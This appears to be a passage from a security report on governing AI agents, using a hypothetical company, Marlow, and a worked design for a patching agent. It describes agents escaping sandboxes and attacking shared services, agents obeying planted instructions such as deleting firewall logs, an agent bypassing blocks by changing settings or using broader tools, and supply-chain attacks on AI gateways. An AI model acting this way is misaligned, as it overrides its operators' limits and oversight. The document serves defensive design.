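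The gaps that IBM and NVIDIA found are the more immediate danger for a company like Marlow, because an attacker can exploit them without an exceptional model. The bug-fixing assistant in IBM's test ran on open-source models from 2025.

### A test that would separate the two readings

Researchers could run an older model and a new one on the same tasks, some of them impossible, in two kinds of sandbox. One would have the settings companies commonly use. The other would have narrow permissions, no known unpatched flaws and connections checked beforehand. Both readings predict escapes from the ordinary sandbox, but they differ on how often the new model would escape from the checked one. If it escapes often, and more often than the older model, sound limits are failing against capable agents. If it almost never does, the main problem is how companies set up their limits.

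Before a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model, Anthropic already asks its testing partners to have the model inspect its sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, with people watching closely and no internet connection. Anthropic recommends doing this inside a second sandbox if possible. It also asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution. Publishing the number of attempts and escapes for each setup would let others use these checks as evidence.

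The test would have to be large. Under the rule of thumb for Marlow's ticket agent, 3,000 attempts without an escape would rule out an escape rate above one in 1,000. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. With 20,000 agents, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 20 escapes on average. Researchers would need about 60,000 attempts without an escape to be reasonably confident that the average was no more than one.

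Even that calculation treats each attempt as independent. OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. A realistic test would run many agents at once, with access to the same package proxy and other shared services. Researchers would have to repeat it for each new model.

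## Whether central controls become shared points of failure

OpenAI's agents got online through the package proxy that the company had given them instead of an internet connection. Companies manage agents through several other shared systems, including the identity provider and the server that runs the policy engine. An agent platform starts and stops the agents, and an AI gateway passes their requests to language models and usually stores the keys needed to use them. These systems make it practical to govern many agents, but a fault or break-in at any one of them can affect every agent that depends on it.

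### One inventory and one place to revoke

Suppose Marlow expands from two agents to 50, each with six credentials. If the teams that built the agents manage the credentials themselves, a technician has to find six credentials to shut out one hijacked agent, and 300 to recover from a wider theft. With a central register and identity provider, the technician can see which credentials an agent holds and revoke them in one place.

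Companies often fail to cancel credentials even after a leak. *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of the leaked credentials researchers tested were still valid. *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a large American technology company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont it had replaced credentials stolen about five months earlier. He tried the stolen credentials, as the company's disclosure policy allowed, and almost all of them worked.

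The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 show both the value and the danger of central control. Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Drift stored the OAuth tokens that companies gave it for this connection. Attackers stole the tokens and, from 8 to 18 August, used them to copy Salesforce data and search it for passwords and cloud keys. Google's threat researchers estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. On 20 August Salesloft, which owned Drift, and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which shut the attackers out of every customer's records without each customer having to act. But the attackers could reach so many organisations because one supplier held all the tokens.

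### Forgotten access at Qubole

Qubole, which processes large datasets inside its customers' AWS accounts, was more careful and never held a permanent key to any of them. Each customer created a role in its own account and allowed Qubole's account to use it. When Qubole needed access, it named the role and presented a code called an External ID, and AWS issued temporary credentials.

In *Trusted by Default*, Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) describe how an intruder with credentials from Qubole's own account followed the same procedure between 14 and 26 October 2026. Every request they traced to the intruder included an External ID and succeeded. Short-lived credentials gave little protection because the intruder could request new ones.

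Sentra, the data-security company that discovered the theft, reports in *Inside the Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the intruder needed about a second to take on each role and read about 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes. Sentra counts more than a dozen hacked organisations but also refers to dozens of affected customers, so the total is uncertain.

Most of the roles were not otherwise in use. Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole* (2026) reports that many organisations had stopped using the platform without withdrawing its access. Sentra found that the roles had been dormant since the spring, so a central inventory that closed any role unused for 90 days would probably have removed them before October. In this case, the customers needed more central control over their suppliers' access.

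They could also have restricted which addresses requests could come from. The intruder used a rented server and a commercial VPN instead of Qubole's network, so a rule that accepted only Qubole's addresses would have blocked the requests. Okta, the identity company, said that a similar rule stopped attackers from using a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. Such a rule would not stop an intruder working from inside the supplier's network, and somebody has to update it whenever the supplier's addresses change.

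### Two attacks on one AI gateway

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway, twice in 2026. The dates and times below come from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and, for the second attack, the maintainers' later account, reported in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). PyPI is the public index developers use to install Python packages.

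| | First attack | Second attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 24 March | 21 October |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | A compromised security scanner | A leaked key to LiteLLM's agent platform |
| Time on PyPI before quarantine | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official container images | Not affected | Also replaced |

The scanner in the first attack was Trivy, which LiteLLM used to look for weaknesses in its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer name three causes: every step of the build ran in one shared environment, that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases, and LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, although it needed only to read code.

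The malicious gateway then collected credentials from the machines that installed it. Help Net Security reports that one security company linked files in the stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains. A second company counted nearly 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset, but stressed that these were exposures, not confirmed breaches. Three days after the first attack, the same group published a malicious version of Telnyx, a kit for voice agents. According to Help Net Security's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026), researchers think the credential used to publish it came from the LiteLLM theft.

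Developers detected the malware in March largely by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that they noticed it because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed.

LiteLLM responded by planning separate environments for each build stage, short-lived publishing credentials and a waiting period before it adopts new versions of third-party software. The October attacker got in by a different route, the master key to LiteLLM's agent platform. Somebody had accidentally published the key on 27 May. Staff soon removed it from view and marked it for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker entered the platform and took a GitHub token that agents used to propose code changes. The token carried the organisation owner's rights over every code repository, although proposing a change requires far less access.

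Releases still needed two approvals. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, because it wanted to release more often. The attacker had already used the owner's token to steal two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

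Gateways are attractive targets because they hold many API keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found attackers had used AI agents to search for keys in exposed AI applications, including LiteLLM gateways, for about a month from 3 October. The agents' records listed hundreds of targets, though the attackers may not have broken into all of them.

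### A sandbox's own installation kit

Tensorlake sells sandboxes for running agents and the code they write. Developers connect to the service with a kit they install from npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. On 8 October 2026 attackers published a version of the kit, 0.5.144, that stole credentials.

Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran on the developer's computer or the company's build server as soon as somebody installed the kit. Tensorlake's sandboxes were still sound, but the kit ran outside them, on machines that may hold passwords and publishing credentials, so a developer could lose those credentials without starting a sandbox.

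Researchers detected the malicious version of Tensorlake's npm package about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 every 11 minutes. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious one. But The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the attacker's first malicious files had been in Tensorlake's code repository, under a maintainer's name, for about a day before the release. The project's own release system then published them.

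The malware also made central revocation risky. It kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and could run code designed to wipe the user's home directory if the victim cancelled the token. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises removing the malware's monitoring program before cancelling credentials. The thief can use the token in the meantime, so the clean-up has to be quick. If Marlow had a single command to revoke every developer's tokens, running it too early could trigger the wipe on every infected machine at once.

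Attackers have compromised other safety software. In May 2026, they published malicious versions of packages from Guardrails AI, which makes software that checks the inputs and outputs of language models (The Hacker News, *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages*, 2026).

### When agents and checks fail together

In a correlated failure, several parts fail for the same reason. Suppose an attacker sends the same planted instruction to all 50 of Marlow's agents, and the instruction has a 1% chance of working on any one of them. If the agents' weaknesses are unrelated, there is a 39% chance that at least one agent is hijacked, but almost no chance that five or more are. If the agents all share one model and respond identically, there is a 1% chance that all 50 are hijacked and a 99% chance that none are. The expected number of hijacked agents is 0.5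 in both cases.

Agents that use different models can share a framework, the code that connects a model to its tools. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes releases that ran a credential stealer every time Python started. An agent built on such a release would be exposed whichever model it used.

The same problem affects safety checks. If two checks examine each action, the share of attacks that gets past both is

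share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose each check misses 5% of attacks on its own.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Attacks that pass both | Out of 10,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, if the checks are independent | 0.25% | 25 |
| 20% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 100%, if they fail on the same cases | 5% | 500 |

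In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automatic classifier missed. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Commands that looked harmless to the classifier probably tended to look harmless to people as well.

Attacks on one model often work on others, but the rate varies widely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The attacks worked 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also by Zou and colleagues, describes a later competition that is closer to Marlow's situation.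 People made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, and successful attacks transferred well between models and tasks. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the rates could be quite different today.

### Stopping or continuing when a policy server is down

A company has to decide in advance what its agents should do when they cannot reach the policy server. A system "fails closed" if it refuses all requests during an outage, and "fails open" if it allows them.

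Stopping agents is more disruptive when they depend on several central services. If an identity provider, a policy server and a gateway are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, each is down for about nine hours a year. An agent that needs all three could be unavailable for about 26 hours a year. At Marlow, a two-hour outage during the working day would delay about 30 tickets.

Letting agents continue without checks is much more dangerous. An attacker could disable the policy server and then use a hijacked agent with no limits, for example to copy the whole device-records database.

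A compromise is to give each gateway a signed copy of the rules, which it can use for up to an hour if the server is down. The gateway still checks every request, but a permission that Marlow withdrew just before the outage might keep working until the copy expires. Marlow could also vary how it treats requests by how much harm they could do.

| Request during an outage | What happens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
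| Read one device record for an open ticket | Continues for up to an hour under the saved rules | A recently withdrawn permission may still work |
| Finish installing a patch | Continues | One change goes ahead without a fresh check |
| Start patching another server | Stops | The server stays unpatched for longer |
| Give an agent new permissions | Stops | Urgent work may need a person |

The right choice for patches also depends on how urgent they are. Marlow's plan for the cPanel flaw left 14 hours to spare, so the work could have stopped for two hours and still finished in time. A 15-hour stop would have left some servers exposed after the attack became public, and technicians would have needed a way to patch them without the agent.

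Cutting off access to contain an attack can also hinder recovery, as it did at Rackspace. On 17 November 2026 intruders used leaked credentials to enter Rackspace Spot, a cloud service, and could read passwords and keys that customers had stored there. The company learned of this from a customer the next day. Infobae's *Atacantes entraron a la nube de Rackspace con credenciales filtradas* (2026) quotes a co-founder of Platform9, which developed Spot with Rackspace, as saying they deliberately cut all access while they secured the system. For a time customers could not manage their clusters or change credentials that the intruders might have read. Rackspace restored full service on 21 November.

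Cutting access was probably still the safer decision, because the intruders might otherwise have read the replacement credentials too. But customers needed another way to cancel the old ones.

### Separate cells

A company can limit the damage from a central failure by dividing its systems into cells, each with its own gateway, policy server and credentials. If Marlow split its 5,000 machines into five equal cells, a stolen gateway key would give an attacker access to 1,000 machines instead of all of them. Marlow could also upgrade one cell at a time, so a malicious gateway release would expose only the first cell's credentials if somebody detected it before the next upgrade.

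Uber had a similar barrier, a separate cloud environment for the work of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others. In October 2026, attackers stole credentials from Fireworks. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that they took data on at least 16,236 drivers, but the separate environment kept them out of Uber's other systems. It did not reveal the theft, because the attackers used valid credentials and set off no alerts.

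Cells require money and staff time. Marlow would have five gateways and five policy servers to patch and monitor, and an agent that needed data from two cells would need a connection between them, which an intruder could also use. Cells also give much less protection if one administrator account controls all of them, or if they all run a gateway with the same unknown flaw.

### Split administrator rights

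Marlow could extend its two-administrator rule for erasing laptops to every change in its access rules. It could also put different people in charge of its identity provider, policy server and logs, so that an intruder who took over one would not control the others.

The two approvals have to depend on separate credentials. LiteLLM's second attacker got both engineers' tokens through one account, which could also override the protections on the code. Marlow should give each approver a physical security key and make sure no single administrator can replace another person's key or switch off the two-approval rule.

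Requiring a second approver delays urgent fixes, especially at night, when two people have to be awake. LiteLLM relaxed its own rule to speed up releases, and the attacker exploited the weaker rule within days. If the usual procedure is too slow for urgent work, Marlow would do better to have a second approver on call than to allow exceptions.

### Emergency accounts and offline recovery

If the identity provider fails, administrators may be unable to sign in to repair it. Companies therefore keep a few emergency accounts that do not depend on the usual sign-in process. Microsoft advises its customers to have at least two. Marlow could keep the security keys for these accounts in safes at two depots and alert several people whenever anyone uses one of the accounts.

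An emergency account is dangerous because it bypasses normal controls. Somebody also has to test it regularly, or the company may discover during an outage that its key no longer works. Two accounts are probably enough for Marlow, because each extra one is a powerful credential to protect.

Offline recovery covers failures that an emergency account cannot repair. Marlow would keep copies of its access rules, agent register and clean installation files somewhere its network cannot reach. The register should list which systems each credential opens and how to cancel the credential in each one. With such a list, a Rackspace customer could have cancelled the exposed passwords directly in its database or other cloud services while Spot was closed.

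Keeping the copies current takes work, and a practice recovery might take several technicians a day. But companies may need the copies even after a service comes back. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026) reports that Rackspace later decided to close Spot altogether and gave customers until 8 December to move their work elsewhere.

### When a second supplier helps

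Using products from different suppliers can prevent one flaw from affecting everything, depending on whether an attacker has to defeat both products or only one. Suppose each of two gateways has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and the break-ins are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every key | Chance of losing half the keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gateway with every key | 2% | 0% |
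| Two gateways, each with every key | About 4% | 0% |
| Two gateways, each with half the keys | 0.04% | About 4% |
| Two gateways, each with one part of every key | 0.04% | 0% |

The second arrangement keeps agents running if one gateway fails, but it nearly doubles the chance of a complete theft. The third makes a theft more likely but smaller. The last protects best against theft because a thief needs both parts of a key to use it, but the agents stop whenever either gateway is down.

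Products from different suppliers may also share more weaknesses than they seem to. Two gateways can rely on the same open-source package or cloud provider, and two models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study did not measure how often two models would miss the same attack, but it is a reason to test a second checker on attacks the first one missed before relying on it.

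For Marlow, a second model is probably most useful as a check on high-risk actions, because an attacker would have to fool both models. Giving half of the 50 agents a different model would make it less likely that one planted instruction hijacked all of them. But if any agent could reach the finance system, the attacker would need to fool only the weaker model. Marlow would also have to test two models after every update.

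## A worked design for an agent that patches company machines

Patching is a hard case for all four views because updates have to reach every machine and usually run with full control of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an update agent with broad write access to files on company devices. In their example, a malicious insider outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

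An agent that can write to every file can delete logs as well as replace programs. Marlow's logs would be safer if it divided the job so that its patching agent never needed write access. Telling the agent to leave the logs alone would protect them only if the model followed the instruction.

### Building the design

1. The agent proposes an update. It reads security notices and the list of Marlow's machines, then fills in a form with the product, the version, the group of machines, a deadline and a reason.
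2. An origin checker, which is conventional software, downloads the file from the supplier's known address and ignores any link in the notice. It checks the supplier's signature, compares the file's hash with one that the supplier publishes elsewhere, and signs the hash with its own key.
3. An engineer reads the proposal and the result of the check. To approve the release, the engineer uses a physical security key to sign the hash, the list of machines and the schedule.
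4. A fixed installer on each machine checks both signatures and installs the file when the machine's turn comes. It can't run any other command. It keeps the previous version, but restores it only with a fresh approval, since an old version may contain a known flaw.

The form has no field for a command or script, because an agent that can write a script for another system to run effectively gains that system's rights. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) warns that the automated systems companies use to release software often have broader rights than the agents that trigger them.

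*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the same division as an increasingly common pattern, in which a model proposes actions and ordinary software approves, carries out and records them. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent* covers roughly the first step. According to its documentation, the agent needs only read access to device and security data, and it recommends fixes. But Microsoft says the agent runs with the identity and permissions of an administrator's account, and that nobody can stop or pause a run. Marlow would do better to give its agent a separate account that it can disable at any time.

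The patching agent holds no signing key. A gateway records its requests, so it does not need to write to the logs. Two administrators must act together to change its role.

Marlow also has to secure its device manager, because an intruder with one administrator's account could use it to install a malicious program without going through the installer. The two-administrator rule that CISA recommended after the Stryker attack would prevent this, because it also covers changes to applications, scripts and roles.

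| Component | Identity | Permissions | Network zone | Token lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patching agent | Its own certificate | Read notices and the machine list; submit proposals | Agent zone, with access to the gateway, identity provider and model supplier | 10 minutes |
| Origin checker | Its own certificate and signing key | Download from listed suppliers; sign results | Checking zone, with access to those suppliers | 10 minutes |
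| Approving engineer | Personal account and physical key | Approve, reject or pause a release | Administrators' zone | 1 hour |
| Update server | Its own certificate | Deliver approved files on the approved schedule | Update zone | 10 minutes |
| Installer | The machine's certificate | Install files with both signatures; report results | The machine's own zone, with access to the update and log servers | 10 minutes |
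| Log server | Its own certificate | Add new entries, never change old ones | Log zone, with no outbound connections | None needed |
| Two access administrators | Personal accounts and physical keys | Change roles and rules together | Administrators' zone | 1 hour |

These lifetimes are illustrative. For comparison, *Hardening Intune*, from the security consultancy TrustedSec, recommends that administrators hold Intune roles for at most four hours at a time and the most powerful Microsoft role for at most one hour. A signed release must last longer than a token because installation takes about two days. Marlow could let each approval expire after 72 hours so that nobody can reuse it later.

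### Four failures

The numbers in this test are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- In the broad-access setup, the agent has a permanent administrator key for the update server and device manager. It can write to any file, doesn't check signatures, and updates all 5,000 machines at once.
- In the new design, 100 machines get an update first. The rest wait 24 hours and then update evenly over the next 24.
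- The poisoned update is for a program that runs on every machine.
- A machine counts as exposed if the failure could change its software, settings or logs before anyone intervenes.

| Failure | Exposed with broad access | Exposed in this design | Control that stops the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned update, altered after the supplier signed it | 5,000 | 0 | Origin check |
| Poisoned update with a valid signature, noticed within 24 hours | 5,000 | 100 | Staged release |
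| Poisoned update with a valid signature, noticed after 30 hours | 5,000 | 1,325 | Staged release |
| Planted instruction to delete firewall logs | 5,000 | 0 | No write access to machines or logs |
| Stolen agent token | 5,000 | 0 | Token useless without the agent's private key |
| Agent seeks a shortcut around full disks | 5,000 | 0 | No write access to machines |

A validly signed update with a hidden backdoor, like the one in SolarWinds' software, would reach all 5,000 machines in either setup, because neither the origin checker nor the engineer would have a reason to stop it.

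The installer would then run the file with full control of each machine. In an ordinary example from *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Intune runs an installation script as SYSTEM, a Windows account with more access than any normal user. The script puts files in folders that only administrators can change. A malicious file with the same rights could steal passwords and alter the machine's own logs, though not the copies already on the log server. Egress allowlists could still stop the backdoor from contacting its operators.

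**Planted instruction.** Marlow should assume that the agent will obey the insider's request about firewall logs, or a similar one that an attacker hides in a security notice. In Goel's small experiment, which used one model and ten runs per test, an agent followed planted instructions in nine runs. Filtering the text it read cut this to five. Limits outside the model worked better. When Goel removed secrets from the agent's environment, the number of runs in which it exposed them fell from ten to zero.

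In Marlow's design, an agent that obeys a harmful instruction can still submit a misleading proposal. The engineer may catch an unnecessary update, but won't see a necessary one that the agent fails to propose. An instruction to ignore a particular notice could therefore leave 40 servers with a dangerous flaw. Marlow could run a daily script that checks its machines against CISA's list of exploited flaws and alerts an engineer if nobody has proposed a fix.

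**Stolen token.** The agent's token is useless without its private key, but an attacker who takes over the agent's program can use both. They could then submit proposals and read the machine list. This would not change any machine, but the list shows which patches each of the 5,000 machines lacks, which would help the attacker plan a break-in elsewhere. Marlow could reduce the damage by giving the agent group names and counts instead of machine names and addresses. A limit of ten proposals a day would stop the attacker from overwhelming the engineer.

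**Shortcut around a block.** Marlow asks for a patch on 40 servers by Friday, but six have full disks. With broad access, the agent might change a clean-up setting in the device manager to delete old logs. That setting could apply to all 5,000 machines, though only six need the space. In the new design, the installer reports six failures and stops, so those servers stay unpatched until a technician frees disk space.

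Goel also tested whether an agent would use a more powerful tool than its task required. The agent used a general command tool in four of ten runs, though all ten needed only simpler file tools. Without the command tool, it never exceeded its task, but it completed six runs instead of seven.

A very capable agent might instead attack the services it can contact, as OpenAI's agents did. If it took over the gateway, it could forge proposals but not the two signatures on a release. An intruder who broke into the identity provider could still sign in as both administrators of the device manager, which would put all 5,000 machines at risk.

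### Delay, staff time and blocked work

Suppose Marlow releases 20 updates a week, each to an average of 500 machines. The following costs are also illustrative.

| Cost | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | 1 hour for the origin check, 4 for approval and 48 for staged release | The last machine gets the update 53 hours after the proposal |
| Approval | 15 minutes for each update | 5 hours of staff time a week |
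| Updates the checker can't verify | One a week, which takes an engineer an hour | 1 hour a week |
| Failed installations | 1% of machines, at 10 minutes each | About 17 hours a week |

The total is about 23 hours of staff time a week, and most of it goes on failed installations that an agent with broad access might have fixed by itself. Marlow could recover much of this time without giving the agent more power by having an engineer write a fixed clean-up job that deletes temporary files but leaves logs alone. If the job resolved four failures in five, the weekly total would fall to about nine hours.

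The two-day delay is small compared with how long companies usually take to install patches. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites an industry report in which the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. But the article says the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to less than seven in 2025. Two days is almost a third of that time.

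### When a flaw needs fixing within hours

The normal schedule is fast enough for some urgent work. In June 2026 CISA (2026) directed US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer less serious ones. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports a three-day limit for certain flaws. The directive doesn't bind a haulage company, but Marlow's 53 hours would meet that limit with 19 hours to spare if the agent submitted its proposal immediately.

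Attackers can move much faster. In May 2026, researchers used Claude Code to study a patch for Drupal, software for running websites. According to SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, they had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch came out, though a person had to help when the model got stuck.

Attacks sometimes begin before a patch is released. PHP2Shell is an attack tool for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the fix. A company that patched every server within a minute of the release would still have been exposed.

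Marlow therefore needs a way to protect servers that it can't yet patch. For the PHP flaws, ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking such systems offline. The SC Media column suggests treating "unpatched and mitigated" as a separate state from "unpatched and exposed", and authorising somebody in advance to act. NIST's *Improving Enterprise Patching for General IT Systems* also covers isolation as an alternative to patching.

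For a flaw in Marlow's 40 internet-facing servers, an illustrative urgent plan might look like this:

| Time after the notice | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | An on-call engineer blocks internet access to the 40 servers |
| 45 minutes | The origin checker finishes checking the patch |
| 1 hour | The engineer approves it, and four servers install it |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | If those four work, the other 36 start updating |
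| 2 hours 30 minutes | All 40 servers have the patch |

The servers would be exposed for 15 minutes after the notice instead of up to two and a half hours, and a visibly faulty patch would hit only four of them. But customers couldn't book lorries online while the servers were cut off. The outage might last longer, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. In some cases, CISA's directive requires agencies to check for a break-in that happened before the patch, and Marlow should do the same before it reconnects a server.

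The agent could recommend cutting off the servers, but an engineer should decide. Otherwise an attacker could publish a convincing false notice and get the agent to take Marlow's booking site offline.

### Objections from each view

Identity specialists would probably welcome the separate accounts but object to the installer, whose identities always have full control of 5,000 machines. Its code limits what it normally does, but an attacker who found a flaw in that code could use all its rights. Marlow could put only the final installation step in a small program with full control and run everything else under a weaker account.

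Advocates of per-task permissions would object that the agent can always read the whole machine list. They would show it only the machines that run the product named in the current notice. A thief would then learn much less, but the agent might miss machines where the flawed component is inside another product. Marlow could split the work into a broad search that returns only product names and a second task limited to the relevant machines.

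NVIDIA's testers and others who favour isolation would put little trust in the engineer's approval, since reading a form can't reveal a backdoor. They would spend the money on blocking outbound connections from the patched machines and on separate update servers for different parts of the company. These measures would help most against a quiet backdoor, which the rest of the design handles badly.

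The cyber agencies could object that a list of missing patches is sensitive, so the agent shouldn't read it. They could add that an engineer who sees 20 sound proposals every week may stop reading them carefully. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives them some support. It examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Only two could make changes, both within narrow limits, and neither had been through a controlled comparison in live operation. Like the other 20, Marlow's agent can't make changes, but the agencies might still want it to start with something minor, such as printer driver updates.

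### When a script would do better

Most of this design is conventional software, so Marlow might not need an agent to write the proposals. CISA's directive ranks flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a supplier publishes the facts about a flaw in a fixed format, a script can combine them with Marlow's machine list and apply the ranking. The script will give the same answer every time, and instructions hidden in a notice can't redirect it.

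Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about monitoring. They find that specialised models are better suited to frequent, repetitive scoring, while language models are more useful for interpreting alerts and connecting them with recent changes. Some of the practical systems they describe use a language model to write rules for a cheaper detector. Marlow's agent could draft a rule for a new supplier, and an engineer would check the rule before the script used it.

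The agent is more useful when a notice is in ordinary prose, when a flawed component has a different name in each product, or when the first 100 machines report confusing errors. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) suggests that models could recommend speeding up, pausing or reversing a release, while people remain accountable for it. Demand for this kind of interpretation is growing. Disclosures of new flaws doubled between January and July 2026, according to a Google finding cited in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*.

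If 16 of Marlow's 20 weekly updates came from suppliers with reliable, structured notices, a script could propose those and leave four for the agent. Planted text would then have fewer chances to influence a release, and most patching would continue if the model became unavailable. A smaller company that gets nearly all its software from one supplier could probably do without the agent. Marlow's old Wednesday script would be enough if it also checked each update's origin and installed it on a small group of machines first.
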